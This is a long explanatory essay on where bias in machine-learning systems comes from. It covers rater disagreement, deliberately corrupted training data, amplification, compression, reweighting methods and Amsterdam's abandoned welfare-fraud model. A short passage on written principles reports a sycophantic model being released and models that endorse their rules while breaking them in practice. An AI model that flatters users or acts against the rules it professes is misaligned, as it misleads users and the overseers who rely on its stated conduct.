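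The measure probably also captures more than inconsistency. For each rater, it compares how much scores vary among requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary among requests picked at random. But requests on the same theme are not equally harmful. A person who gives 10 to a question about helping a suicidal friend and 90 to a request for a suicide method has judged each request on its merits, yet scores as less consistent than someone who gives both 90. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

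Asking people to rate the same thing twice helps distinguish disagreement from noise. If Maria rates a request 80 both times and John rates it 20 both times, they disagree. If each gives it 80 one day and 20 the next, the difference is noise. The average is 50 in both cases. More ratings or clearer questions would help with the noise, but someone has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

The closest thing to this test in the PluriHarms data is three pairs of requests that one researcher judged to be equivalent. In 71% of cases a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. Most people were fairly consistent, but enough were inconsistent to affect the results when only a few people rate each item. The evidence is weak because only one researcher judged the pairs, and small changes in wording can change what a request means.

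Repeating questions to check whether raters are consistent can miss differences in how they interpret those questions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet each may give the same answers every time.

Some disagreement comes from who the raters are. Li and colleagues found that people who had met more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, and that men and people with more education gave lower ones. But raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact, compared with 27% for features of the requests. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests, so people may disagree less in ordinary use. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted which raters were inconsistent, so a developer can't reduce this inconsistency by recruiting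 a different group.

How developers combine conflicting ratings also affects the trained model. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, and raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers. The team then trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, averaging by 0.229, and majority voting by 0.158. Using only answers on which everyone agreed reduced it by 0.039, but this also excluded most of the data. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that majority voting loses information about how strongly people object.

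### Who the raters are

Before chatbots became common, researchers noticed that raters' beliefs influenced the labels used to train software that detects toxic posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. More conservative raters also found those posts less offensive (−0.37), but they tended to rate harmless posts in African American English as more toxic. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings for anti-Black posts.

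The raters' race mattered less. Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white raters scored them 3.59. A company that balances its raters by race may therefore still get a narrow range of opinions. One widely used toxicity detector's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs, but this does not show who labelled its training data.

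More recently, Ali and colleagues tested whether such differences carry over into language models. They estimated that men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. They then trained separate models on each group's ratings. A model trained on women's ratings was about 3 percentage points less toxic than one trained on men's. Training on white rather than Black participants' ratings, or on liberals' rather than conservatives', raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. A language model scored the trained models, so these results also depend on how it scores toxicity and emotional awareness. In this study, the choice between majority voting and keeping every rating made more difference than the sex of the raters.

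Public preference datasets seldom record who the raters were, so few developers could check whether their raters resemble their users. The PRISM dataset does record this, but its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses those records to choose a representative panel of raters by lottery.

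Another approach is to give each person a model trained on their own ratings. In the PRISM-X experiment, this added only 1.5 points out of 100 to the gain from training on everyone's ratings. This may be because people mostly reward the same things, such as longer and more specific answers. The original participants also supplied only about 46 ratings each on average, which may be too few for a model to learn one person's tastes.

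Language models are a poor substitute for missing raters. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using that person's demographic details and written values. Overall, the simulated raters ranked the four models in nearly the same order as real people did. But when shown a participant's actual conversations, they picked that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), telling a model to judge text as a member of a particular group moved its ratings in the direction of that group's real ratings for only 5 of 11 groups.

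### Written principles instead of ratings

Ratings leave the goal unstated, so some developers write it down. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares answers against a list of principles, and its judgments replace many of the human ones. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because explicit rules need not inherit raters' preference for agreement. Anyone can also read a written rule such as "do not flatter the user" and object to it, whereas a bias toward flattery is hard to see in a million comparisons.

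But a rule has no effect unless training and testing enforce it. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy in April 2025 but still released a sycophantic model. The company concluded that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" and that it needed strong tests of whether models follow them. A model can also endorse its rules in conversation while breaking them in practice, as in the shipping experiment.

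Principles also need interpretation. A rule that answers should be helpful doesn't specify whether to inform or to comfort, so the model applying it will choose based on its own training, which may include human ratings. Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance bypasses disagreement among the people affected and may impose a narrow set of values.

Asking users to write the principles does not fully solve this. Before rating anything, PRISM's participants wrote a statement of how an AI should behave and scored the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy. Kirk and colleagues found that these scores only weakly matched the reasons participants later gave for their choices. However, two years later, 92% of the returning participants agreed that their original statement still reflected what they wanted, though people may be inclined to approve of their own words.

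The PRISM-X experiment also put information about each participant into the model's instructions. Some versions received only demographic details, and others received a summary based on the person's written wishes and past ratings. People picked these versions as the best opening answer 18% of the time, compared with 22% for the original model, which had no such information. Much of the difference was due to the instructed versions writing shorter answers. People liked those answers less, but their ratings don't measure whether a shorter answer served them better.

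## How much of the bias comes from the data

Missing groups, prejudiced decisions, badly chosen targets and raters who enjoy flattery can all bias a system through its training data. Finding one of these faults does not show how much of the bias it caused, even though the list seems to support Magerman's view that the data holds the "root cause of bias". A data set can have several faults at once, and developers also make choices about the model itself. To measure the effect of one fault, researchers can add a known fault to a data set and see what changes.

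### Damaging data on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately biased the training data in seven data sets that are popular in fairness research. Five are tables of facts about people or places, and two are collections of medical images. The team made eight comparisons between groups, because it used the Adult data set, from the 1994 US census, to compare both men with women and married with unmarried people. In each comparison, it either removed examples of the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. It left the test data unchanged.

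The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points. For men and women in the Adult data, this is the share of men earning over $50,000 whom the model identifies, minus the corresponding share for women.

| Groups compared | No damage | Disadvantaged group removed | One in five positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
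| Income: married and unmarried | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Reoffending: white and Black | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Local crime: white and other | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment: white and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Credit: over 25 and younger | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays: men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions: light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing every woman from the training data, the most extreme form of underrepresentation, widened the income gap no more than mislabelling one high-earning woman in five. Removing 80% of the women left the gap at 9 points. Across the eight comparisons, removing the whole group clearly widened the gap only for women in the income data and the X-rays. This fits the earlier evidence that some groups gain little from adding more examples of that group.

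In the reoffending data, flipping every Black defendant's label made the model much worse for both Black and white defendants. It recognised only 7% of the Black defendants who would not reoffend (the positive label here), down from 68%, and only 22% of such white defendants, down from 85%. This data looks like an exception because the gap between the groups shrank slightly. Another type of model recognised nobody in either group, so its gap was zero and a developer who looked only at the gap would have called it perfectly fair.

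Balancing the number of examples from each group does not prevent bias caused by false labels. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) describes a model that marks out areas in medical images. It reports that when the model was trained on equal numbers from each age group but with biased labels, the performance gap between age groups was 66% wider than in the baseline model.

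### How proxies concentrate the damage

None of the models in Ceccon's experiments received group membership as a feature, but some could infer it from other features. To measure how easily, the team trained a second model to predict each person's group and scored it from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The score was 0.93 for sex in the income data and almost 1 for sex in the X-rays, but only 0.68 for ethnicity in the employment data. The four comparisons with scores above 0.9 also had the four largest gaps when all the labels were false.

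As with the loan clerks' decisions, false labels harm a group most when the model can recognise it. In the income data, flipping all the labels cut women's true positive rate from 53% to 5% and left men's at about 60%. In the employment data, where the model could not easily tell the groups apart, the true positive rate fell from 79% to 66% for the disadvantaged group and from 83% to 75% for white people.

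The data sets differ in many respects, so this pattern alone would be weak evidence that proxies matter. But the team also removed the features most closely related to group membership, one at a time, and found that flipped labels then widened the gap less, so label bias does more harm when the data contain strong proxies.

### Limits of the comparison

The experiments measure how much harm a fault does when present, not how common the fault is. If real records often leave out whole groups but seldom contain false labels, underrepresentation could still cause more bias overall than false labels do. Most of the data sets are also small tables, so the results are weak evidence about a chatbot trained on trillions of words.

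Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased", by which they mean only that it is a random sample of the original data, so the test labels keep any faults they already had. A large gap could also exist before the researchers altered the data, as it did for unmarried people. About 45% of married people in the income data earned over $50,000, compared with 7% of unmarried people, so a model that predicts a high income only when the chance is better than even will miss many unmarried high earners. The experiments do not show how much of that initial gap comes from the data and how much from the model.

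More surprisingly, Ceccon's team also claims that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are false, leaving the group out of the training data can be better for that group than including it. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation, a measure of how much results varied between runs. The exception was unmarried people, and leaving them out had narrowed their gap even when their labels were untouched. The team warns against using its results to excuse neglect of inclusion. It suggests using scarce data about disadvantaged groups for testing first, because developers need that data to discover any gap.

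Some bias arises before anyone chooses whose data to include or labels it. In *Why eliminating A.I. bias is harder than it seems*, Kahn (2022) describes a study of software that classifies brain activity from scans. Even when researchers trained it only on Black Americans' scans, it did worse for Black patients than the standard version did for white patients. The researchers were not sure why, but they suspected that scientists had used mainly white patients to draw the accepted map of brain regions and calibrate the scanners. If so, the bias still comes from how people collected the data, but choosing different patients would not remove it.

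### When a model's output is more skewed than its data

In 2020 a program for sharpening blurry photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same program would make everyone look African if it were trained on photographs from Senegal. Stinson (2025) recounts the exchange in *Fuck the Algorithm* and argues that algorithms can be biased too. LeCun's own description gives that view some support. He said that the program made everyone look white but that its training photographs showed mainly white people, and the data alone does not explain the difference.

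Researchers call it amplification when a pattern is stronger in a model's output than in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured it in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), using a model that identifies what people in photographs are doing. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but only 16% of the people the model identified as cooking in new photographs.

A model can exaggerate an imbalance in its data by always giving the most likely answer. Suppose it sees 200 photographs of people cooking, 66 of men and 134 of women, and the person's sex is clear in half of each group. The model labels the clear photographs correctly. For the others, "woman" is correct about two-thirds of the time, so it always answers "woman". It therefore labels 33 of the 200 people as men, or 16.5%, compared with 33% in the data. Answering "man" for a random third of the unclear photographs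 would make the totals match the data, but would lower accuracy on those photographs from 67% to about 56%.

Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification without changing the training data by adjusting the model's predictions as a group to bring them closer to the recorded shares. This raised men's share of the cooks to 20% with almost no loss of accuracy.

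A simple model can also amplify a pattern in its data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that logistic regression, a common statistical model, increased the racial disparity in data from the COMPAS risk score by about 21%.

Always choosing the likeliest answer explains only part of the amplification. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) found amplification even in the probabilities a model assigned before it chose an answer. The researchers suspected overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), a controlled study by Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, found that amplification occurred mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than what the model was supposed to predict. For example, if a woman is easy to recognise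 in a photograph but cooking is not, the model can use her sex as a clue that she is cooking. Amplification also varied with the model's capacity, overconfidence and training time.

Design matters for image generators too. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), 58% of the training photographs showed women. A shallow generator nearly reproduced this split, while deeper ones exaggerated it. Training a new model on an old one's output can add to the bias. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a model labelled people as women 90% of the time in activities where women were 70% of the training data. As the researchers fed its labels back into training, those activities became even more female and mostly male activities became even more male.

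The evidence on language models is more mixed. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared OLMo 7B, an open language model, with its pretraining text. The pretrained model underrepresented women in various occupations more than the text did, but later training to follow instructions reduced the bias. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared ten models with data on drug use, diabetes and salaries. The models enlarged between 15% and 44% of the effects in the data and weakened or reversed others. Gemma 3 27B, for example, associated minorities with more marijuana use than the majority, although the data showed the opposite. But the models had not trained only on these records, so their errors could still come from their training text.

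The same objection applies to a stronger claim about ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical notes. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found that 65.6% of the model's significant associations with demographic groups contradicted its training corpus, and concluded that most of the bias came from the model. But ClinicalBERT's developers started with a model already trained on general text, so some of the contradictions may come from that text rather than from the way the model learns.

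A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will copy, enlarge or shrink a pattern in its data. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), no theory yet predicts which changes to the training data would produce the behaviour developers want, so they still try to reduce bias by trial and error.

### Making models smaller or more private

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Hooker (2021) argues that bias also comes from how a model is designed. When developers choose a design that improves one property, such as accuracy or size, they also change properties they did not measure. One of her examples is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a model and adds random noise. This protects the people in the data, but it reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English. A plausible reason is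 that accuracy on a rare pattern depends on a few records, so limiting the effect of each one reduces that accuracy more.

Her other main example is compression. Developers shrink models to make them cheaper to run, by deleting many of the adjustable numbers (pruning) or storing them less precisely (quantization). In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained models to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Deleting 95% of the numbers reduced accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the share of non-blond men misclassified as blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for women. The researchers link this to the training data, in which blond women made up 14% of the photographs and blond men less than 1%.

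Those percentages are relative increases from very different starting points. Applying them to the original error rates gives a less clear picture.

| Error | Men: full model | Men: 95% deleted | Women: full model | Women: 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond person called blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond person missed | 63% | 68% | 19% | 27% |

Compression made the models miss more blond people of both sexes, and the increase was larger for women. The full model already missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women, and that gap shrank slightly after compression. The experiment is good evidence that a small loss of overall accuracy can hide a larger increase in errors for some groups than for others. It is weaker evidence that compression widens existing gaps, because the largest gap existed before compression.

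Compressing language models also has uneven effects, but in no consistent direction. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models. With one setting, a model's preference for stereotypes rose by about 6 percentage points in examples about men and fell by about 4 in examples about women, so the overall score hardly changed. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) also found that changes differed between groups without a clear pattern.

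Wu and colleagues also found that compression does not always do the most harm to whatever is rare. On one set of factual questions, compressed models kept a larger share of their correct answers about obscure subjects than about famous ones. The pattern was less consistent on another set. A developer who wants to know which groups compression has harmed has to test each one after compressing the model.

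### Equally accurate models that treat groups differently

*Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (2021) identifies the choice among finished models as a source of bias that researchers have neglected. Suppose a bank tests two models on 800 customers from Group A and 200 from Group B, and each model makes 100 mistakes. The first makes 80 in Group A and 20 in Group B, so its error rate is 10% in both. The second makes 60 in Group A and 40 in Group B, so its error rates are 7.5% and 20%. Both models are 90% accurate and could come from the same training data, so if the bank looks only at overall accuracy, it may pick either one.

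After Ceccon's team removed women from the income data, logistic regression had a gap of 21 points and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a gap of 30. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on positive and negative cases, was nearly the same, at 76% and 77%. With undamaged tables, the choice among three standard models changed the gap by at most 5 points, while flipping a fifth of the labels changed it by up to 13. Bad labels could therefore do more harm than the choice of model in these experiments, but all three models were trained for accuracy, and a different training goal might have made more difference.

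Design can also widen a gap even when the groups are balanced and have the same mix of labels. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that models could exaggerate the difference between a group that is easy to classify and one that is harder. The effect depended on the model's type, size and training time. Developers often stop training early to save time or prevent overfitting. Hooker points out that models tend to learn difficult and underrepresented features late, so stopping early can leave these unlearned.

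Even a complete and accurate record can lead to an unequal result if the objective favours the majority. Suppose a health service has money for two clinics. Fifty people live at each end of a valley 10 km long, and two people live 6 km beyond one end. To minimise total travel, the service puts a clinic at each end. The two outsiders then travel 6 km each, 12 km in total, and everyone else travels none. To minimise the longest trip instead, the service would move the nearer clinic 3 km towards the outsiders, and nobody would travel more than 3 km. Stinson describes the same problem in k-means, a common method of sorting data into clusters, which can place every cluster's centre inside a large group and treat a small, distant group as outliers.

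Stinson's real-world example is the algorithm that assigned British school-leavers' A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results. If no student at a school had ever earned the top grade, it could not give that grade to anyone there, however good the student. Every school's record was in the data, and exam results were arguably less biased than teachers' own grades. Stinson argues that the main fault was that the model tied students too closely to their schools' histories.

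### Magerman's earlier essay

Magerman himself had argued against blaming the data alone. In an earlier, undated essay, he welcomes Facebook's announcement of Casual Conversations, a set of more than 40,000 videos of a diverse range of people, but argues that more diverse data is not enough. He writes that machine learning relies mostly on rules of thumb, because developers can only approximate the solutions to most of the problems involved. They try different designs on an initial data set and keep what works. If that data was biased, the design may suit the people in it, and retraining the same software on better data will not undo those design choices.

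The mechanism is plausible, because developers who tune a model on data with few women may settle on features or a stopping point that works well for men. But Magerman cites no study. His evidence is that retraining hiring software on more diverse data has not helped much, and he names no product for which this happened. False labels could cause the same failure, as they did in the lab technician example. To separate the explanations, someone would have to train an old design and a new one on the same diverse data with the same labels.

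The only hiring product he names comes from Knockri, a company his firm had invested in. He says it performs exceptionally well on tests of bias but gives no figures. He also proposes that engineers who know nothing about existing methods should rebuild these systems, which would discard useful knowledge along with any biased choices.

Both essays trace the bias to data. In the earlier one, biased data leads to biased designs. They disagree about the remedy. The later essay recommends curating the training data until it shows the desired outcomes, but according to the earlier one, the only way to truly fix existing hiring systems is to rebuild them from scratch. If that is right, a bank that filters its mortgage files but keeps its old software may still get biased results.

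### Cause or condition

A model can only amplify a pattern that is already in its data. If half of the people cooking in the training photographs had been men, "woman" would not have been the better guess for an unclear photograph. Men's share was actually 33%, 17 points below half, and the model lowered it by another 17 points, to 16%. Balanced data could have prevented both of these equal gaps, while a model that did not amplify would have prevented only the second. This is a reason to call the data the cause of the bias and the model a condition, as people may call a dropped match the cause of a forest fire and dry weather a condition.

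Whether to call the data or the model the cause of the bias also depends on what people can change. A company that cannot get more photographs of men cooking can still adjust its model's predictions, as Zhao and colleagues did, so it is more useful for that company to call the model the cause. In the clinic example, it makes little sense to call the objective a mere condition, because the record of where people live is correct and changing the objective is enough to halve the outsiders' journey.

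Stinson separates where a bias arises from who is responsible for it, because people may collect skewed data carelessly or in good faith, and the same is true of designing a model. Stinson draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who calls it reckless to create an unreasonable risk knowingly and negligent to overlook one that a person should have noticed. Hooker worries that developers who see bias as a data problem will leave it to somebody else. A developer who has measured how much a model amplifies bias and releases the model anyway cannot claim not to have known, even if the photographs came from another company.

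## Changing the data to match a chosen outcome

A bank that blames its data for a biased mortgage model can collect new records or, as with the health algorithm, train the model to predict something else. Magerman instead recommends filtering the bank's existing records until the approval rate in them is the same for minority applicants as for others. He expects this to make the model treat minority applicants "more fairly than they have been treated in the past".

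The filter is simple in theory, but whether it works depends on why the recorded rates differ and which features the model uses.

### A filter that changes nothing

Suppose 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B have applied for mortgages, and the only feature is whether the applicant's credit score is high or low. Group A has 800 people with high scores, and Group B has 400. Loan officers also approved people in Group B less often than people in Group A with the same score. Overall, they approved 76% of Group A and 34% of Group B.

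To follow Magerman's advice, the bank deletes 553 of Group B's 660 refusals at random, so that the group's recorded approval rate is also 76%.

| Approved in the records | Group A | Group B | Group B after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High credit scores | 720 of 800 (90%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 280 of 299 (94%) |
| Low credit scores | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 148 (41%) |
| Everyone | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 340 of 447 (76%) |

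The model cannot tell the groups apart, so it gives all applicants with high credit scores the same estimate, which is the share of them that the officers approved. It does the same for applicants with low credit scores. Before the filter, the estimates are 0.83 for high scores (1,000 of 1,200) and 0.13 for low scores (100 of 800). After the filter, they are 0.91 and 0.29. If the bank approves everyone with an estimate above 0.50, then in both cases it approves all the high scorers and none of the low scorers, which is 80% of Group A and 40% of Group B.

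The filter changed the files that the model learned from, but not the applicants. Next year, still only 40% of Group B applicants will have high credit scores, and the model is still likely to favor high scores because officers favored them in both groups.

No other edit to the files would have done better, because a model with one feature that takes two values can produce only four rules.

| Who gets a mortgage | Group A approved | Group B approved |
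|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% |
| High scorers | 80% | 40% |
| Low scorers | 20% | 60% |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% |

The approval rates are equal only when the bank ignores credit scores. Even with a lottery, the rates would match only if high and low scorers had the same chance of winning.

The model treats Group B better than the officers did in one respect, since it refuses none of the group's high scorers and the officers refused 30% of them. But the unfiltered model also refuses none of them, because it cannot hold the groups to different standards.

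The filter can change decisions when an estimate is close to the threshold, but it may overcorrect. With a threshold of 0.25, it would raise the estimate for low scorers from 0.13 to 0.29, and the bank would approve everybody. Suppose instead that the model can tell the groups apart and the threshold is 0.40. After the filter, low scorers get an estimate of 0.41 in Group B and 0.20 in Group A, so the bank approves all of Group B and 80% of Group A. Equal approval rates in the training data have produced a gap in the opposite direction. The bank can learn which result it will get only by testing the model on unfiltered applicants.

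If the bank has money for a fixed number of loans and approves the highest estimates first, the filter again doesn't change who gets a loan under the model that cannot tell the groups apart. The model's estimates for high and low scorers both rise, but high scorers still come first.

Filtering also discards information, in this case more than a quarter of the bank's files. An infographic by the Australian Human Rights Commission shows the same drawback with a different filter. In its hypothetical example, lenders used to treat women much worse than men but have been improving, so a model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 rejects too many women. Keeping only recent decisions reduces the bias, but the decisions from 2019 to 2020 alone give the model so little data that it starts to make new errors.

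### Weights and swapped labels

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested ways to remove a gap from training data without deleting so much of it. One is a form of reweighting. Each example gets a weight that depends on its group and its label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

P(group) is the share of files in the group, P(label) is the share with that label, and P(group and label) is the share with both. Multiplying the first two gives the share that would have both if group and label were unrelated. A combination rarer than this gets a weight above 1, and a more common one gets a weight below 1.

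Each group makes up half of the 2,000 applicants in the mortgage files, and 1,100 applicants (55%) were approved. If approval were unrelated to group, approved applicants from Group B would make up 0.5 × 0.55 = 27.5% of the files. They make up only 17%, so each of them gets a weight of 27.5 / 17 = 1.62.

| Files | Actual share | Share if group and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
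| Group A, approved | 38% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Group A, refused | 12% | 22.5% | 1.88 |
| Group B, approved | 17% | 27.5% | 1.62 |
| Group B, refused | 33% | 22.5% | 0.68 |

With these weights, the approval rate is 55% in both groups. Every file stays in use, and the overall approval rate also stays at 55%. The filter had raised it to 76%, which would make a model more lenient towards everyone.

Some training programs cannot handle weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some examples and drop others until the four combinations have the right sizes. They can choose the examples at random or start with borderline cases, where they think prejudice is most likely to have affected the outcome.

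Their most intrusive method, which they call massaging, changes the labels. It turns some refusals in the disadvantaged group into approvals and an equal number of approvals in the other group into refusals, again starting with borderline cases. The number of pairs to change is the gap in approval rates multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total number of people. For the bank, that is 0.42 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000, or 210 pairs.

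None of these methods changes the bank's decisions when the credit score is the only feature.

| Training data | Estimate for high scorers | Estimate for low scorers | Approved in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.83 | 0.13 | 80% and 40% |
| Filtered | 0.91 | 0.29 | 80% and 40% |
| Reweighted | 0.81 | 0.16 | 80% and 40% |
| 210 pairs of labels swapped | 0.79 | 0.19 | 80% and 40% |

### When reweighting helps

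Reweighting works much better in the loan example, where clerks wrongly refused one in five deserving applicants from Group B. As a result, the recorded approval rates were 60% for Group A and 48% for Group B. A model that used postcodes refused everyone from Harbour, where most people belonged to Group B.

Kamiran and Calders' formula gives approved applicants from Group B a weight of 1.125 and refused ones 0.88. In Group A the weights are 0.9 and 1.15. With these weights, the approval rate is 54% in both groups and therefore in both districts. Postcode no longer helps to predict approval, so the model stops using it, and people from Harbour get the same decision as people from Hill.

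The two examples differ in their features. Postcode predicted approval only because it revealed group membership, and reweighting removes that kind of connection. Credit scores also predicted approval within each group, so they remained useful after reweighting and still produced unequal approval rates, because the groups' scores differed.

Real data usually contains both kinds of feature. Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on the American census data, where the task is to predict who earns over $50,000. The share of high earners was 19 percentage points higher among men than among women. A decision tree trained on the original data had a gap of 16.5 points in its predictions. Removing sex from the features left the gap at 16.7 points, presumably because other features, such as whether someone is a husband or a wife, still revealed a person's sex.

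The researchers then duplicated and dropped borderline examples until the training data had no gap. The tree's gap fell to 3.3 points, while its accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 84.3%. They measured both on unaltered test data, so the predictions had really changed. Plain reweighting kept accuracy high but reduced the gap less than swapping labels or choosing borderline cases. Even the crudest method, removing the sex attribute, sometimes helps. On Dutch census data, it cut the gap from 35 to 18 points.

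Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels. Kamiran and Calders proved that if a model predicts every label correctly and the number of approvals has to stay the same, closing a gap always lowers accuracy. With two groups of equal size, each percentage point removed from the gap lowers accuracy by half a point. Closing the bank's 42-point gap would reduce accuracy by 21 points, because the bank would have to change 420 of its 2,000 decisions. But if those decisions were mistakes, disagreeing with them does not make the model worse. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced the labels.

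The formula uses only the number of files in each group with each label, so the weights are the same whether those labels are correct or mistaken. Suppose the clerks made no mistakes and only 48% of Group B could afford a loan. The bank would still approve everyone, and 52 of every 100 loans to Group B would fail, compared with 40 if the clerks were wrong. In Group A, 40 of every 100 would fail in either case.

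### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a system it used on real people. *The Fairness Handbook*, which the city published in 2022, identifies training data as the main source of bias in a model. It also warns developers not to rely on technical solutions alone, because the data reflects inequality in the world.

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing, according to a city official quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to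 125 people a year out of debt collection.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so it differed greatly from the population the model would assess, as Lighthouse Reports explains in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Over 50% of the training examples had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgment.

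The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual features. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer features in the model and to drop age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

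The city tested the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff investigated the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Unlike the false positive rate, it divides by everyone in the group, not only those whose applications were in order.

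By this measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. None of these characteristics was a feature in the model, so other features must have acted as proxies.

The city also found that its caseworkers tended to err in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Rambachan and Roth's theory of selective labels suggests a possible reason. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on less suspicion, a model trained on the results would have tended to rate Dutch applicants as lower risk. Nobody has established that this happened in Amsterdam.

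To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other applications. The city did not try to correct any other bias.

The correction seemed to work. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city's internal tests also showed it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

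Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. For example, if it wrongly flagged 4% of migrant men and 16% of migrant women, and there were equal numbers of each, the overall figure for migrants would be 10%. A city that compared this with 10% for everyone else would find no problem.

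### The pilot and the reversal

In 2023 Amsterdam ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. (The city's page on openresearch.amsterdam dates the pilot from April to August, the Algorithm Register gives April to July, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.)

The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other people, so both biases had reversed. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. The city estimated the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

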